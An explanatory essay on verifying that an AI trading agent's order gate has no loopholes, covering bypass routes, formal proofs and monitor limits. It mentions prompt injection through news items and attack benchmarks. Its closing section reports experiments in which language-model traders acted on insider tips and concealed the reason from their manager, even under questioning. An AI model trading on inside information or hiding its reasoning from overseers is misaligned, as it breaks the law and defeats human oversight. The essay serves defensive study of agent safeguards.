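# Can the operators of an AI trading agent verify that its output restrictions have no loopholes?

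## The agent, its permitted orders and what would count as a loophole

An AI trading agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to buy and sell, and sends the orders to a broker. Its operators usually set output restrictions, which limit what it may send, for instance to orders for certain shares below a certain size. They can enforce these restrictions with an order gate, which is deterministic code between the agent and the broker that checks each proposed order and forwards it only if it obeys the rules. A loophole is any way the agent can still cause an effect that the operators wanted the restrictions to prevent.

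Banks and funds have traded by algorithm for decades. Well before language models could trade, a contributor to the forum LessWrong singled out algorithmic trading as a central case of AI risk because it was likely both to use the most advanced AI and to go wrong. Language-model trading agents became available to retail customers in 2026. According to the consumer finance site Finder, Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull were among the firms that released trading agents that year. Robinhood (2026) announced its product on 27 May. Less than a month later, two members of the US Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the Securities and Exchange Commission whether it had required or recommended guardrails such as funding limits, order-size limits and trade approvals.

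### From the news to the broker

The language model only reads and writes text, and the software around it, called the harness, does everything else. The harness collects prices, the account's positions, recent news and notes from earlier steps, and gives them to the model as a single text. The model answers with either a request for more information or a proposed order that specifies, in a fixed format, a ticker symbol, buy or sell, a quantity and an order type. If the model requests information, the harness fetches it, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026), which presents a framework for building such agents, models each step as a random draw from a distribution over possible actions, given the task and everything that has happened so far. Two runs with the same inputs can therefore produce different orders.

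Most of the retail products connect the model to the broker through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a service offer tools to an AI application. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools, including one that fetches quotes, one that simulates an order and returns warnings, and one that places the order. The list dates from when the product handled only shares.

The gate belongs between the proposal and the broker. (In Vibe-Trading, too, the agent can only propose orders, and a gate checks each one against the user's mandate.) If an order passes, the gate attaches the broker key, the secret credential that identifies an authorised sender to the broker, and sends the order on. A broker may accept an order and the confirmation may get lost, so Wu and colleagues treat a timeout as unresolved, and their software looks for evidence at the broker before it resubmits.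 If a rule limits the number of orders and the gate doesn't count an accepted order whose confirmation was lost, it will later let through one too many.

### What the products restrict

An instruction to the model is not an output restriction. On 22 February 2026 a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde, whose builder had told it to "make no mistakes", tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and sent its entire holdings, by its own account about a quarter of a million dollars. Finder, which reports the incident, says the bot was not connected to a brokerage account. The builder's instruction was text in the model's input, and no code outside the model stopped the transfer. On research budgets, Coinbase likewise tells customers that "an instruction to the agent is not a server-enforced session spending limit."

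The restrictions that the platforms do enforce mostly concern the account, order size, asset type and when approval happens.

Several firms confine the agent to money that the customer has set aside. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* promises that the agent can place trades only in its own dedicated account. The same agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, positions and order history, so the restriction covers trading and leaves reading open. In Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, the broker describes an "AI Partition", a compartment that the customer funds with cash and in which the agent may trade without asking. Coinbase recommends a separate portfolio and leaves the choice to the customer. Webull's disclosures, on Finder's reading, describe no separate account at all. (Every platform in Finder's comparison leaves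 the risk of a bad trade with the customer.)

Limits on order size can be set in dollars or shares. Coinbase lets the customer set a maximum dollar value per order and another for all orders in any rolling 24 hours, and its servers check each new or edited order against both. If the customer sets no limits, there is no cap. Webull's documentation for Singapore describes a small server program that runs on the customer's own computer and refuses orders above $10,000 or 1,000 shares unless the customer changes those numbers. The program can also restrict the agent to a list of permitted symbols, but this restriction is off by default.

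Interactive Brokers has the tightest asset permissions. Its autonomous mode handles eligible stocks and equity options and excludes margin trading, short selling, fractional shares and penny stocks.

Approval screens replace the gate with a person. In Interactive Brokers' standard mode, the investor can review, edit or discard each instruction, and only approved ones become live orders. The hosted version of Webull's service also requires the customer to confirm every order in the app. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, approvals are on by default, though a customer can let the agent trade without them. Public, another US broker, asks for approval once. According to Public's *Agents*, the customer works out a plan in conversation with the model and approves it, and the plan then runs the same way every time.

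### An example, and the claim to verify

The products differ too much to reason about all at once, so the argument from here on uses one simple agent. Its operators allow it to propose

- orders in 50 listed shares, which they have named in advance,
- to buy or to sell,
- for 1 to 100 shares per order,
- at most 20 times a day.

The agent reads prices and news over the internet. The gate holds the broker key, and nothing else should.

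What the operators would like to know is that for every input and every state, no forbidden effect occurs. To put it a little more exactly, let I be the set of everything that could come in, which includes every possible news article. Let S be the set of states that the whole system could be in: the positions in the account, the number of orders so far today, the contents of the gate's memory, the files on the machine. Let E(i, s) be the set of all effects that the system could cause on input i in state s, whatever the model's random draw, and let F be the set of forbidden effects. The claim is then:

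for every i in I and every s in S, E(i, s) ∩ F = ∅.

This is a universal claim, so a single pair (i, s) with a forbidden effect refutes it. Suppose the gate keeps its count of the day's orders in memory and resets it to zero whenever the machine restarts. On a day without a restart, the agent sends at most 20 orders. Then the machine restarts just after the twentieth order one day, and the agent sends 20 more. The earlier days without a violation were no evidence against this fault, because the machine had never restarted at the wrong moment.

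Operators also cannot wait until every case has come up. If all orders are plain market orders, the agent can send 50 × 2 × 100 = 10,000 different orders. If it sent its full allowance of 20 orders on each of 250 trading days, it would send 5,000 orders a year, at most half of the possible ones. Faults like the restart also depend on the sequence of orders, and a full day of 20 orders has 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible sequences, without counting differences in timing or the state of the market.

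Past days are not a fair sample of future ones either, because strangers write part of the agent's input. Anyone who can get a news item in front of the agent can word it to exploit a weakness. Keeping the agent on the broker's own platform does not remove this risk. The broker Public advertises that its agents run entirely on its own infrastructure, but its terms allow for news, research and other data from external websites.

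Good days are still decent evidence that ordinary faults are rare in ordinary conditions, which is a weaker claim but often a useful one. Before it switches on autonomous trading, Interactive Brokers requires at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks, each approved by the customer. It plans to accept an eligibility test for the customer instead, which suggests that the rule is meant to check the customer's experience. Ten trades would provide almost no evidence about what the agent cannot do.

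### Three ways it can fail

The simplest failure is a gate error, in which the gate passes an order that its own rules forbid. The restart is one example. For another, suppose the programmer limits the quantity to at most 100 but forgets to require at least 1. An order to buy −500 shares then passes, and later software may treat it as a sale of 500. Gate errors are the easiest kind of loophole to deal with, because the rules already determine which orders should pass and the operators know which code to check.

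A bypass route is a loophole in which the effect reaches the outside world without passing the gate. In the example, the agent would have such a route if it could read a file containing a copy of the broker key, because it could then write to the broker directly. Something similar could happen with Webull's local server, which takes its keys from the configuration file of the customer's AI application. One of the applications Webull names is Cursor, a coding assistant that reads and edits files. Webull warns customers never to paste the keys into a chat, but whether the assistant could open the file by itself depends on how the customer has set it up.

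A bypass route need not involve an order. Besides order tools that require confirmation, Webull's hosted service gives the agent tools that publish posts and comments on Webull's community pages under the customer's name. Webull classes these as "Non-Trading" and mentions no confirmation for them. Coinbase has a tool that lets an agent send the company messages of up to 2,000 characters, six times a day. It also prohibits withdrawals, except payments of up to 5 USDC (a token that tracks the dollar) to data providers on a list that Coinbase curates. These are documented features and not necessarily defects, but an operator who connected such an agent believing it could send only buy and sell orders would be mistaken.

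Interactive Brokers warns that customers who link an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", are giving it full control of the account, "without any controls or limits". The wording is ambiguous, because the broker describes many limits on linked agents on the same page. The broker probably means an agent that operates the ordinary website through the customer's browser, where the limits of the AI Partition would not apply.

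The last kind is a rule gap, where the gate works perfectly but the rules permit something that the operators meant them to prevent. The example has such a gap because it caps the number of shares but not the amount of money spent. A hundred shares at $20 cost $2,000, but if one of the 50 companies trades at $4,000 a share, a single permitted order costs $400,000 and a day's worth costs $8 million. Webull's local server closes this gap by capping both the number of shares and the amount of money.

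Coinbase caps how much money an agent can spend. It values an order at submission, without fees, so a market order can fill for more than the estimate. The cap also doesn't apply to closing a position, to the take-profit and stop-loss exits attached to an order, or to conversions and transfers between the customer's own portfolios. Some of these exemptions are sensible, because a cap that blocked exits could trap a customer in a falling position. Whether they are a loophole depends on the cap's purpose. They are if the customer wanted to limit how much the agent could sell in a day, but not if the customer only wanted to limit new risk.

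That dependence on purpose makes rule gaps harder to look for than gate errors. One finds a gate error by comparing the code with a specification, the exact written statement of what the gate must allow and refuse. Finding a rule gap requires comparing the specification with what people wanted, which they have rarely written down in full. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists acting beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority" among the risks of AI agents. That wording touches on the same difference, since an order can stay within the actual authority and still fall outside the intended one.

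### The reference monitor

Computer security has a model for the gate, called a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, set out the idea of a mechanism that stands between a computer's programs and the resources they use, and allows or refuses each request. The system must invoke it on every request, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

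The first condition is also called complete mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made it a design principle that the system must check every access to every object for authority. For the trading agent, this means that every action of the restricted kind must pass the gate. A bypass route breaches the condition, and a check that the agent can skip does not satisfy it. Robinhood's tool for simulating an order is separate from its tool for placing one, and Webull only recommends a preview before each order. Neither the simulation nor the preview is therefore a gate, though the warnings may be useful and both firms may run other checks when the order arrives.

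How well the gate resists tampering depends a good deal on where it runs. Coinbase enforces its limits on its own servers, where neither the prompt nor the agent can change them. Webull's local server reads its caps from settings on the customer's computer, so a program that can edit those settings could raise the caps.

The gate is built from ordinary code to keep it small enough to analyse completely. In the example, it needs a list of 50 symbols, a few comparisons and a counter, which a careful reader could get through in an afternoon. A second large language model that screens the first one's orders may be useful as an extra check, but it is not a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, because nobody can analyse such a model completely.

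Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles applies to the gate. It should base decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that it refuses anything the rules don't mention. The example follows this principle by permitting 50 named shares and nothing else. The products follow it inconsistently. Coinbase refuses an order it cannot value when a limit applies, but it has no cap for customers who set no limits. Webull's local server permits every symbol when its symbol list is empty.

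All three of Anderson's conditions concern enforcement. In the textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals*, the protection system defines the specification and the reference monitor enforces it. A gate could meet all three conditions and still forward the $400,000 order, because the rules it enforces measure order size in shares rather than dollars.

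## What can be proved about the code that checks orders

Formal verification is meant to prevent faults like the restart. It is a machine-checked proof that a model of a program satisfies its specification in every case the model covers. Two theorems seem at first to rule out such a proof for the order gate.

### Two impossibility results

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Suppose a checker could tell, for any gate program, whether it ever forwards a forbidden order. For any program P, we could write a gate that first runs P and then, if P finishes, forwards a forbidden order for 500 shares. This gate is unsafe exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936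 that no algorithm can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved a similar result about permissions in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They described a permission system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying rows and columns. They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it. For the trading agent, the right might be permission to read the broker key. They showed that the commands can imitate any computer, using the table as its memory, so that the right enters such a cell exactly when the imitated computer halts. Therefore, no algorithm can answer the question for every permission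 system.

Both results are about methods that must work for every program or every permission system. The operators need an answer for only one gate, and they can choose how to write it. If they leave out loops that might run forever, use a fixed list of symbols and keep the counter between 0 and 20, the gate cannot contain anything like P. If the operators still can't verify the gate with their tools, they can replace it with a simpler one.

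Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that an algorithm can decide whether a program could ever gain a given right if no command can add rows or columns to the table of permissions. With three programs, four files and two rights, the table has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 yes-or-no entries and therefore 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible states, which a computer can search. But an ordinary operating system lets programs create files and start other programs. Operators who want this kind of proof for the whole machine would first have to prevent both.

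### Proving the example gate

The example agent can send 10,000 different orders, and the gate's counter can have 21 values, from 0 to 20, so there are 210,000 cases. The gate should forward the order in the 200,000 cases where the counter is below 20 and refuse it in the other 10,000. A laptop can test all 210,000 cases in seconds.

This check fully covers how the gate handles orders that obey the size rule, but it would miss the order for −500 shares because −500 is not a permitted quantity. The list of cases has to include everything the agent could propose. If the gate stores the quantity as a 32-bit integer, there are 4,294,967,296 possible quantities and about 9 trillion cases. At a million cases a second, the check would take more than three months.

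An SMT solver can do it much faster. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, and the solver determines whether a set of conditions on numbers and other data can all hold at once. One treats the quantity as an unknown q and looks for a value that the gate accepts and the rules forbid. For the gate that forgot the lower limit, the conditions are

q ≤ 100 and (q < 1 or q > 100),

and the solver will return a solution such as q = −500. After the programmer adds the lower limit, they become

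1 ≤ q ≤ 100 and (q < 1 or q > 100),

which is a contradiction. The solver reports that no solution exists, and this covers all four billion quantities at once.

The daily limit depends on what happened earlier, so it needs an argument about sequences of orders. Let c be the gate's counter and f the number of orders it has actually forwarded that day. The claim is that f ≤ c ≤ 20 at all times, and the proof is by induction:

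- At the start of the day, c and f are both 0.
- If an order arrives and c is below 20, the gate adds 1 to c and forwards the order. Both numbers go up by 1, so f is still at most c, and c is still at most 20.
- If an order arrives and c is 20, the gate refuses it and neither number changes.

So the gate never forwards more than 20 orders, whatever the agent proposes. This short proof covers all 10⁸⁰ possible days without listing any of them.

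They don't cover the restart, though. A restart is another kind of step, which sets c to 0 and leaves f unchanged, so f may then be larger than c. If the model contains no restarts, the proof is still valid for the model.

Something similar happens if the operators run two copies of the gate side by side to handle orders faster. Suppose the counter stands at 19 and each copy receives an order. Both read 19, find that it is below 20, write 20, and forward their order. Now 21 orders have gone out but the counter shows 20, so anyone who checks it will think the limit held. A delay can make this much worse. Suppose one copy reads 0 in the morning and stalls while the other sends 20 orders. The stalled copy then writes 1 and sends its own order, after which the agent can send another 19, for a total of 40.

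The induction went wrong because it treated reading, checking and raising the counter as a single step. A better model splits each copy's work into reading the counter, writing it and sending the order. With the counter at 19 and one order for each copy, these events can happen in 16 different sequences, 12 of which let through a twenty-first order. This doesn't mean that the fault occurs 75% of the time, since the steps take microseconds and two orders may very rarely overlap. A lock that admits only one copy at a time repairs the gate, and the induction holds again as long as the lock works.

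### Exploring every state

A model checker automates this kind of search. The user describes the starting state and the possible steps, and the tool follows every step from every state it reaches and looks for one that breaks a rule. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, 2025) uses a model checker on a pricing agent called Chimera, in which a language model sets the weekly price and advertising budget of a simulated online shop. A rule-based guard corrects any proposal outside its limits. For example, if the model proposes a 60% price increase, the guard cuts it to 50%.

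Akarlar described the guard in TLA+, a language for specifying systems that change step by step, and ran its model checker over 52 simulated weeks. The rules were a minimum margin, a maximum price, a maximum advertising budget and a maximum weekly increase in that budget. The checker generated 174,268,417 states, 7,639,419 of them distinct, and found no violation.

Each week, the simulated agent chose one of four price changes (−50%, 0, +20% or +60%) and one of six advertising budgets, giving 24 combinations. Over 52 weeks, more than 10⁷¹ sequences are possible, but many lead to the same state, and the checker needs to explore each state only once. The published total of 174,268,417 fits this explanation exactly, since it equals one starting state plus 24 successors for each of 7,261,184 states.

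Akarlar overstates the result by calling it a mathematical proof that holds whatever the language model proposes. The model could propose a price cut of 37%, which the checker never tested. The guard's formula is simple enough that it probably handles such a cut correctly, but proving that would take a symbolic argument like the one about q.

In addition, the check covered the TLA+ description rather than the program running in the shop, and Akarlar gives no proof that the two match. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses this gap for Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several servers and has its own TLA+ specification. The company, which sells testing software, considers formal specification an excellent start but warns that the real code is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions.

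The specification and verification took Akarlar about 40 hours. In the simulations, the agent without a guard broke the rules up to 82.7% of the time, depending on its instructions, while the guarded agents never did. Each simulation used the same random seed, so these figures come from a single run per setting.

### Checking each action with a solver

A solver can also check each action just before the agent takes it. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Vibe-Trading) proposes such a system, called Executable Proof-Constrained Action (ePCA). The agent must state its action in a fixed format. Ordinary code translates the action into a formula, and the SMT solver Z3 checks whether the current state, the action and the safety rules are consistent with each other. The system allows the action if they are and blocks it otherwise.

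The safety proof is an induction like the one for the order gate. The system starts in a safe state, each permitted action leads to another safe state, and a blocked action changes nothing. The proof assumes that the formula correctly describes what the action will do, that the agent cannot change the rules or the recorded state, and that every action goes through the check.

One of the test cases has almost the same form as the limit of 20 orders. In it, an agent may transfer at most 500 units in total, and only a user with a high privilege level may change that limit. Some attacks split a large payment into small transfers, and others try to change the limit. ePCA classified every sequence correctly for the five language models that produced valid runs, and it blocked no legitimate payments. A conventional rule checker, which checked each action separately, was 50% accurate for four of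 the five models. With a language model as the judge, accuracy ranged from 43.3% to 100%.

The proof predicts a perfect score here, because both attacks break a rule that the solver has been given. Wu and colleagues present the experiments as illustrations of the mechanism rather than as a statistical measurement. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision on average, excluding the time the language model took to write its proposal.

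In a longer test, a language model tried for 12 rounds to get confidential data out of a simulated company network. In the sixth round, the system let it read the database and marked the session as tainted. From then on, the rules forbade any switch to the public network, and every attempt failed. The threat model excludes side channels, so the result covers only the routes that the rules describe.

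ePCA's question to the solver is weaker than the one about q. It is whether the action *can* be consistent with the rules. In the transfer case this is enough, because the old total and the amount determine the new total exactly. But suppose that a rule caps a day's spending at $5,000 and the agent proposes a market order for 100 shares. There is some price at which the order stays below the cap, so the formula has a solution, and the order could still fill at a higher price. A gate for market orders should look for an outcome that breaks the rules and forward the order only if there is none.

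The paper also draws too strong a conclusion from undecidability. It argues that because the behaviour of language models is undecidable, an attacker can certainly bring an unguarded model into an unsafe state. Undecidability only means that no general procedure can determine whether such a state is reachable. It gives no reason to expect that attackers will succeed against an unguarded agent, though there are other good reasons to expect this.

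### A gate inside a proof assistant

In a proof assistant, people write definitions, programs and proofs in one formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proofs. Unlike a model checker, it does not need a finite number of states. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, used the proof assistant Lean 4 to build a gate for agents that call software tools. It allows a call exactly when

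- at least one rule permits it,
- every applicable requirement holds,
- no applicable rule forbids it, and
- the evaluation of the rules produced no error.

Because of the last condition, missing or malformed data leads to a refusal. Rules can refer to earlier events. For example, a rule can require the agent to look up an order before changing it. One set of rules includes a limit on the number of calls, which is the kind of rule the example gate needs for its 20 orders.

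Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history of events, the code that evaluates the rules agrees with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. Lean checks this proof once, when the operators build the policy, so no proof is needed for each call. A script also searches for unfinished proofs, since Lean lets authors put a placeholder where a step is missing.

People must judge whether the rules themselves are right, because the proofs would not reveal a wrong or missing rule. A language model helped draft the rules, and people corrected them by hand. As with ePCA, the guarantee also depends on the gate receiving accurate facts about the outside world and on every call that matters passing through it.

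To keep its order counter accurate, an order gate could use LEANGUARD's protocol, which records a reservation before carrying out a call and keeps it, with any quota it uses up, if the result is unknown. The gate would then count an accepted order even if its confirmation got lost. This would also prevent the race between two copies, as long as each reservation is in the history before the next decision begins. LEANGUARD's theorem covers only one decision on one given history.

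Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD on 278 simulated customer-service tasks with five language models. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. With it they made none, which Sankar and colleagues acknowledge is guaranteed by the gate's design, and a replay of every run confirmed it. The task completion rates are more informative. Agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without the gate and 68.9% with it. When the gate also told the agent which rule it had broken, they completed 70.9%, which was no longer a statistically significant difference from the rate without the gate.

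The gate's proved code still let through some calls that it should have blocked. Certain actions required the customer's confirmation, and in the experiment another language model simulated the confirmation screen. That model sometimes produced a wrong record, such as an approval that ignored the customer's payment limit, and the gate applied its rules correctly to the wrong record.

A second benchmark measured resistance to attacks and included 95 finance cases. The success rate of attacks fell from 35.6% to zero when the attacker instructed the agent directly, and from 27.6% to zero when the instructions were hidden in material that the agent read. But the success rate on legitimate finance tasks also fell, from 86.7% to zero, because the researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything. A gate that refused every trade would have stopped the attacks equally well, so these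 figures are hardly any evidence about a gate that has to let good orders through.

In the finance cases, LEANGUARD stopped 835 market orders because they had no price, so it couldn't determine their effect. This is the safe way to handle the problem with ePCA's question. Such a rule would block all of the example agent's plain market orders. Its operators would have to switch to limit orders, which fix the worst acceptable price, or have the gate calculate with a cautious upper bound.

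### Proofs about trading venues

Finance had some experience with formal verification before language-model agents arrived. Aesthetic Integration, a company founded by Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich, developed a tool called Imandra for reasoning about trading algorithms. *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (Passmore and Ignatovich, 2017) presented the tool to researchers in automated deduction. In a Global Trading interview, *With Denis Ignatovich and Grant Passmore, Co-Founders of Aesthetic Integration*, the founders describe building a formal model of a large investment bank's European dark pool, a private venue that doesn't display orders before they trade. They used the model to verify that the pool matched orders fairly.

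One property to check is whether a customer's identity affects the priority of an order. Aesthetic Integration points out that this is hard to see in trading records, because the pool needs the identity for other purposes and the data are noisy. With a formal model, one can compare two cases that differ only in the customer's identity and look for any situation where the orders are ranked differently. If there is none, identity does not affect priority in the model.

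Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, apply the approach to the dark pool of the Swiss bank UBS, which had just agreed to a $14 million settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They argue that Imandra could help prevent further fines. The case study was part of the company's entry in a competition held by UBS. It is decent evidence that one can state fairness rules precisely enough to prove them. Because it looks back at faults the regulator had already described, it doesn't show how many unknown faults the tool would have caught.

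Imandra's early work also concerned a different layer from the agent. Sketis' *Grant Olney Passmore on Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*, a report on one of Passmore's talks, lists several layers of financial software, with venues at the bottom and trading algorithms further up. Imandra had worked mainly on venues until the talk. Venues are probably easier to start with because they match orders by fixed rules. An order gate also follows fixed rules, unlike the language model.

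### Bugs in verified systems

The best evidence on what proofs miss comes from another field, distributed systems, which spread data over several servers. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months reviewing and testing the code of three research systems that came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs.

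| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs could make servers crash or hang. For a trading agent this would often be harmless, because a stopped gate sends no orders. Some of the others would matter more. After a crash, Verdi tried to read its saved state from disk. If the operating system returned a temporary error, such as one caused by too many open files, Verdi carried on as if no state had been saved and no earlier operations had happened. A gate with this bug would reset its order counter to zero.

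Another bug in Verdi let a client put a line break into a command so that the server read it as two commands. If an order gate copied a free-text note from the agent into its message to the broker, it could likewise approve one order that the broker reads as two.

The specification bug in IronFleet was a missing requirement. The system contained code to ensure that it carried out each request only once, even if the request arrived twice, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not consider the property part of what they had set out to prove. A user who had seen only the word "verified" could easily have assumed that the proof covered it.

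Two of the bugs in IronFleet's verification tools could make the tools accept incorrect programs. Such tools belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a verification result to hold. For the order gate, the trusted base includes the compiler, the operating system, the clock that decides when a new day begins, the storage for the counter and the interface to the broker.

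Defenders of formal methods can point to the last column of the table. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the protocols, the hardest part of such systems, and found none. Comparable unverified systems have many known protocol bugs. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objected to a summary of the study that had left this out. On this view, a proof is valuable because it narrows down where a fault can be. The bugs were in interface components, typically a few hundred lines long, and reviewers and testers can concentrate on those. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and it had no bugs in its shim layer.

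Jones (2017), replying to Faria in the same thread, considered the comparison unfair because the study did not compare verified systems with systems that had received the same effort using other techniques. This objection is strong for software with tens of thousands of lines, but weaker for an order gate, since Akarlar needed about a week of work and LEANGUARD's customer-service rules take up 583 lines.

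A proof may also be less useful for a gate, because the gate's comparisons are so simple that a careful reader could probably check them without one. The counter is more difficult because it has to stay correct through restarts, simultaneous orders and lost confirmations. Any proof should include these events in its model, even though leaving them out would make verification much easier.

They can also test the specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages a program, for example by removing a statement, and then runs the proof again. For the gate, one could delete the line that raises the counter. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't contain the daily limit. This only works for rules the programmers put into the code. The example gate doesn't cap spending, so it has no line to delete for that rule.

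## Permitted orders that have forbidden effects

Even a gate that provably follows its rules checks only an order's symbol, side and quantity, and the number of orders placed that day. Much of trading law concerns other things, such as who the counterparty is and what the trader knew and intended.

Suppose the example agent buys 100 shares of one company ten times in the morning and sells 100 shares ten times in the afternoon. All 20 orders pass the gate. If the agent was reacting to public news, this is ordinary trading. If another account with the same owner took the other side of every trade, it may be wash trading, which means trading with oneself to give a false impression of activity. If the agent had read a confidential message about a takeover before its first purchase, it may be insider dealing. The 20 orders are identical in all three cases, so a check that uses only the orders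 cannot distinguish the cases.

A fourth category is spoofing, which *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) defines as manipulating prices by placing orders that are not intended to trade. In one simulation it describes, a program trained only to maximise profit learned to spoof, provided it could place and cancel limit orders. The example agent can't spoof if the gate permits only market orders, which normally trade at once. Operators who switch to limit orders to control the price could permit only those that lapse unless they trade immediately, which would leave the agent nothing to cancel.

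The size limits also help against manipulation, because 2,000 shares a day will hardly move the price of a large company. They don't help much against insider dealing, which doesn't depend on moving the price.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and intervenes when the program is about to break a rule. The order gate is a monitor of this kind. Schneider showed that the rule must meet three conditions:

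- One can judge each run of the program on its own, without knowing what the program might have done in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later makes it acceptable.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are safety properties. The daily limit is one, because the twenty-first order breaks it immediately and no later order can undo the violation. A rule that the agent must eventually sell every share it buys is not a safety property, because the agent could always sell tomorrow.

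The monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, because it has no way to prevent their violation. Schneider's example is a limit in seconds on how long a program may wait for a resource, since a monitor cannot stop time from passing. A similar case for a trading agent would be a rule that no stock may ever make up more than 10% of the account. The gate can refuse purchases, but a rise in the stock's price can break the rule without any order.

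Part of insider-dealing law is close to a safety property. Manabat explains in *Artificial Insider* that the US prohibition rests on Rule 10b-5, a general ban on fraud in securities trading that doesn't mention insider trading. Under the classical theory, corporate insiders who hold important non-public information must disclose it or abstain from trading. In 1997 the Supreme Court extended liability to outsiders who trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source.

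"Disclose or abstain" resembles one of Schneider's examples, a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The trading version would forbid orders in a company's shares once the agent has read inside information about that company. ePCA's rule for tainted sessions had the same form. To apply the trading rule, the gate needs a record of everything the agent reads, with inside information labeled. Schneider warns that such a rule achieves its purpose only if its writers have identified every way of reading a file or sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

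### Rules that compare runs

An operator might prefer a more lenient rule, under which the agent may keep trading as long as the inside information makes no difference to its orders. No monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce exactly this rule. Suppose a tip is either good or bad, and the agent either buys or sells. An agent that ignores the tip can produce four runs:

1. good tip, buy
2. good tip, sell
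3. bad tip, buy
4. bad tip, sell

An agent that follows the tip produces only runs 1 and 4. A monitor that checks each run separately and accepts all four must accept these two, so it can't allow the first agent and stop this one.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such rules their name. Let T be the set of all runs a system can produce. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable *sets* of runs, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. The paper's main examples concern secrecy, where a secret input must not affect what an outsider observes. (An agent's orders can also leak secrets this way, which belongs in the discussion of network access.) Another example is a limit on the average response time over all runs, which one slow run may exceed without breaking the rule.

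Making a gate stricter can cause an agent to violate a hyperproperty. If a new restriction happened to block runs 2 and 3, the orders of the agent that ignores the tip would always match the tip. This can't happen with a safety property, because removing runs from T leaves the remaining ones inside P.

A monitor can instead enforce a stricter safety property that guarantees the hyperproperty, but it will then refuse some harmless runs. Abstaining, for example, blocks all four runs, including those of the agent that would have ignored the tip.

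| Rule | Kind of rule | What the gate would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 orders a day | Safety property | Its own count |
| No trading after receiving inside information | Safety property | Everything the agent has read, and what was public |
| Inside information must not affect the orders | Hyperproperty | What the agent would have done without it |
| No wash trading | Safety property, if purpose is ignored | Who owns the account on the other side |
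| No spoofing | Depends on intent | Whether the trader wanted the order to trade |

Spoofing is difficult for a different reason than the hyperproperty, because it depends on the trader's intent. A trader who cancels because the news has changed and a trader who never wanted the order filled can leave the same record. One could add an intent field to the record and call the rule a safety property, but nobody would know how to fill in that field. A gate could limit or ban cancellations, but that would also stop some honest ones.

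### Trading on a tip

*AI Decides to Engage in Insider Trading* (Schneier, 2023) describes a 2023 experiment in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, had GPT-4 play a stock trader at a fictional company. The model's manager wrote that the company needed better results, the model failed to find safer trades, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Another employee then passed on a tip about a profitable trade and pointed out that management would not approve. GPT-4 often made the trade and left the tip out of its report to the manager.

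GPT-4 is now several generations old, but *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scenario with seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. It tested each model under four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, with 100 trials per combination, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of these runs. Teams of three agents, which shared the work of gathering information, forming a strategy and deciding, did so in 68.2% of theirs. In 62.2% of all their runs, the teams made the trade, hid the reason in their report and kept hiding it under direct questioning.

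These rates are averages over conditions that include instructions to be ruthless, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary trading agent would do this. The models are also smaller and older than current frontier models, which may behave differently. But an order gate would offer no protection in this scenario, because it permits buying shares in a listed company. Training on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, reduced the teams' rate from 68% to 37%.

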